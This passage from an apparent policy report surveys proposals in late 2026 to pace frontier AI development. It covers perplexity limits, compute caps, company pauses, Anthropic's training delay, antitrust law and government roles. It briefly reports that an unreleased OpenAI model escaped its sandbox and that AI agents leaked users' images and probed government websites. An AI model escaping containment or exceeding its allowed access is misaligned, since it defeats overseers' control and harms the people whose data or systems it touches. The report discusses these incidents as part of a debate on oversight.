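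These arguments are stronger against a long pause than against a pause of a few weeks to write rules. But Davidmanheim's version has no deadline, and governments and companies have often taken years to agree on much simpler things. Adding a deadline, with a cap on research compute as the default if the talks fail, would make it more practical.

### What each scheme needs

Several of these schemes depend on the same records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, notes that a company could evade almost any restriction on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Auditors therefore need a full account of a company's computing even to enforce a waiting period, which isn't defined in terms of compute. An audit with the 6% error that Dean and Larsen hope for would still leave room for evasion. If that means six percentage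 points, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, or 40% more research compute than the cap allows.

| Scheme | What it restricts | What it misses | What auditors need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity limit | Base models that predict text better than the agreed value | Post-training, and better methods found on small models | A common secret test, access to base models, and logs that would reveal undeclared runs |
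| Cap on research compute | The share of chips used to make AI more capable | Growth in the total number of chips, and ideas that need few experiments | Complete computing logs, and a definition of capability research |
| Waiting period | Use of the newest models for AI research | Research by people and older models | Records of what each model does inside the company, and complete computing logs |
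| Kaplan's combined measures | Nothing until a rule attaches consequences to them | Abilities that the tests don't cover | Tests of base and finished models, and an agreed way to estimate AI's contribution to research |
| Full stop to training | All training, including small experiments | Theoretical work, data collection, and cheaper ways to run existing models | Evidence that no chips are training models, including at companies that reject the agreement |

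## What the laboratories and researchers have said and committed to

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their training in the second half of 2026, but no two companies have agreed on a point at which both would stop. In July, 1,386 people at frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow everyone together.

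By September the researchers' employers were saying much the same. On September 12 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

### OpenAI's pauses and promises

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August, before the November proposal, that OpenAI was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

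The pause that Altman and Brockman later disclosed began on 20 September, according to SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report in The Verge. OpenAI halted training and evaluation and stopped letting its top models use software tools. Agents had also leaked users' images and probed government websites, according to the summary. The September pause may have been an extension of an earlier pause or a separate one.

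OpenAI had a perplexity score for its unreleased model by 22 November, so the pause lasted two months at most for some of this work. It had also released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, eight weeks after the pause began. The episode shows that OpenAI can stop when it wants to, but a company that pauses on its own initiative also decides alone when to resume. Pachocki's milestones are meant to take that decision away from OpenAI.

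Altman's post of 22 November gave Pachocki's essay the chief executive's backing but added little else. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Altman says he hopes the field can agree to common limits and calls doing so "very wise", but he does not commit OpenAI to a limit.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman go further by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), the limits could loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment grows and as people's abilities grow. Laboratories would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

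Pachocki's limit would end once people could understand and monitor AI well enough. Altman and Brockman's might have to remain even after the alignment problem was solved, because they argue that a perfectly aligned system could still be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Perplexity is a poor measure for a limit set relative to people, because people predict text worse than a small model from 2019. OpenAI would need another measure of how far ahead of people a model is.

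Altman and Brockman also write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and they think every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. The promise is strong, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had broken it by building a given model.

Pachocki was blunter in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 7 December. "We must establish a stopping point," he said, adding that his greatest fear was an AI arms race. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls for a 'Stopping Point' on AI*, quotes him as saying the right approach is "to not train things that we cannot control". OpenAI has set up extensive monitoring since the Hugging Face break-in, but Pachocki does not think that will be enough, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared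 Progress Metric* (2026).

He also said that laboratories really want to slow down, but that a company acting alone risks handing control of the technology to whoever carries on. This seems to conflict with his promise in September that OpenAI would withhold further scaling unilaterally "as needed", but the two statements are compatible if OpenAI would stop alone only in an emergency.

### Anthropic's data, proposed law and delay

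Amodei welcomed OpenAI's figures as a step towards a yardstick for capabilities, Newsroom America reports. Anthropic answered more fully on 4 December, when Kaplan published the company's loss curve "in kind" and wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others, according to oaoage. Kaplan objects to using perplexity as a limit, but not to publishing it.

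Amodei had set out Anthropic's own programme on 30 November, the same day as the OpenAI essay. His second pacing essay outlines a law with five parts:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- pacing of the frontier.

The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. An administrative process would guard against arbitrary decisions. Amodei considers blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", a phrase Lifland quotes. Like Pachocki's proposal, this pairs a threshold with a condition for crossing it. The main difference is that the government would block models that didn't meet the condition.

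Amodei would also let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and he does not want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from being sued for harm they cause.

In the same essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, so it now had to explain the delay to public shareholders.

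Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Between August and November, the loss of Anthropic's three internal models fell by about 0.006 every six weeks, which is the difference between the September and November models. Lifland's estimate that such a delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days is a better guide to its effect on safety. The extra security could still be worth having, because a stolen model can't be recovered.

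StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter called Archimedes asked whether the pause might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one generation and been about to spend its computing power on post-training anyway.

The loss curve Kaplan published four days later makes the question more pressing, because Anthropic's strongest internal model dates from November. A company that has just finished a base model has plenty of work to do besides starting another. But another commenter, Jacob Young, pointed out that employees would probably expose a pause that was a cover for racing ahead. METR's team inside Anthropic could also compare the delay with the company's earlier training plans, if it has access to them.

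Amodei writes in his second essay that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI has promised never to build superintelligence if doing so meant giving up human control. Neither company has named the evidence that would make it stop, which weakens both commitments.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

According to Faisal, Anthropic was the first rival laboratory to respond to Pachocki's proposal. No laboratory had agreed to a limit by 7 December, including Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers, though several of their leaders and employees have spoken about pacing more generally.

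Google DeepMind has come closest to backing the proposal. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that it called for strict limits on the same day as OpenAI and Anthropic. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) adds Microsoft. That call is compatible with Pachocki's idea, but it doesn't commit Google DeepMind to basing limits on perplexity or to any particular value.

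Musk, whose company owns xAI, had responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had named chief scientist of its superintelligence laboratory in 2025, commented on the employees' statement in July. Zhao wrote that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad implementation could make things worse. Both remarks predate the perplexity proposal, and Zhao was speaking in a personal capacity.

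Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Pachocki's limit would last until monitoring reached its milestone, which could easily take longer than that. If Chinese developers stayed out of the agreement, they could catch up with the American companies' base models while those companies waited, and the pressure to abandon the limit would grow every month.

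### Governments

The American government's closest response to Pachocki's proposal was a comment on Amodei's plan. AIAIAI.FYI reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called that plan regulatory capture, meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. The criticism has some merit for rules that only large companies can afford to follow, but it is weaker against a perplexity limit, which would bind the leading laboratories first and leave smaller ones free to catch up.

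On 7 December The Rupture Brief described government's role so far as that of a plaintiff, because of California's suit against OpenAI. That role may change. Lotz notes that power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for new restrictions on AI development are growing.

### Whether competitors may agree on a limit

Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult. The main reason is antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that break it can owe three times the damage they cause. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty specifically mentions agreements that "limit or control" technical development. A promise between rivals not to train better base models fits that description fairly closely.

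Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust law. An engineers' society had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids led to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected its argument that competition itself was too dangerous. In their essay, Altman and Brockman also make a case for competition, which they credit with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

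The president's signature on the White House accord would not settle the antitrust question either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that tacit approval from government officials did not excuse a price-fixing scheme by oil companies.

Some parts of Pachocki's proposal carry much less legal risk than others. A company can generally publish its own loss curve, and rivals can usually discuss how to evaluate a dangerous model, provided they don't use the discussion to agree on prices or product plans. Each company could also choose a limit independently, which is how Kaplan seems to read the proposal. The legal risk rises when one company's promise depends on another's, but that dependence is also what would make a shared limit attractive.

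The government could remove most of the difficulty. If a law imposed the limit, companies would have no private agreement to defend. Congress could also pass an exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the government approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Doing the same for AI would require a willing administration, and Trump promised in September not to limit AI development.

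### The range among independent researchers

The disclosure pleased almost everyone who had been asking for data. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" Cotra was very glad and hoped other companies would follow. Mowshowitz also thanked OpenAI, and called on Anthropic to publish its own scores or explain why perplexity was a poor metric. Kaplan did both four days later. Mowshowitz also wants Google and every other frontier developer to publish their scores.

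Larsen, Lifland and Westover would accept a perplexity limit but prefer other forms of pacing. Mowshowitz finds perplexity a highly useful but incomplete measure. Stein-Perlman thinks it is too easy to game and would rather cap computing power. O'Shei rejects it outright as a safety gate.

Faisal relays a doubt about motives from MIT Technology Review. When a company worth a trillion dollars warns that its technology is dangerously powerful, the warning can also serve as marketing. OpenAI's chart is good publicity for its pretraining team, but a pause in training is expensive, which is a reason to doubt that marketing is the motive.

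Anthropic's promises got a similar reception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with Amodei about state laws and liability, but considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". Lifland supports the first three parts of the proposed law and the government's power to block models. He disagrees with what he takes to be Amodei's view that careful companies and American rules could make the risk very small. He thinks reducing it that far would take many years of slowdown, which America's lead over China does not allow without an international agreement.

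### Commitments as of 7 December 2026

Agreed between companies:

- the voluntary White House accord on monitoring, outside checks and safety standards.

Done or promised by one company alone:

- OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September.
- OpenAI published its perplexity figures and signed agreements with four outside assessors.
- Anthropic published its loss curve and gave a METR team employee-like access.
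- Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks.
- Anthropic will try a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

Only proposed:

- a shared perplexity limit, with its value, starting date and milestone
- a common test for comparing companies' base models
- shared norms for evaluating models between 0.68 and 0.70
- Kaplan's combination of several measures
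- Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence relative to people
- a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and a government power to block training
- an international agreement that includes China.
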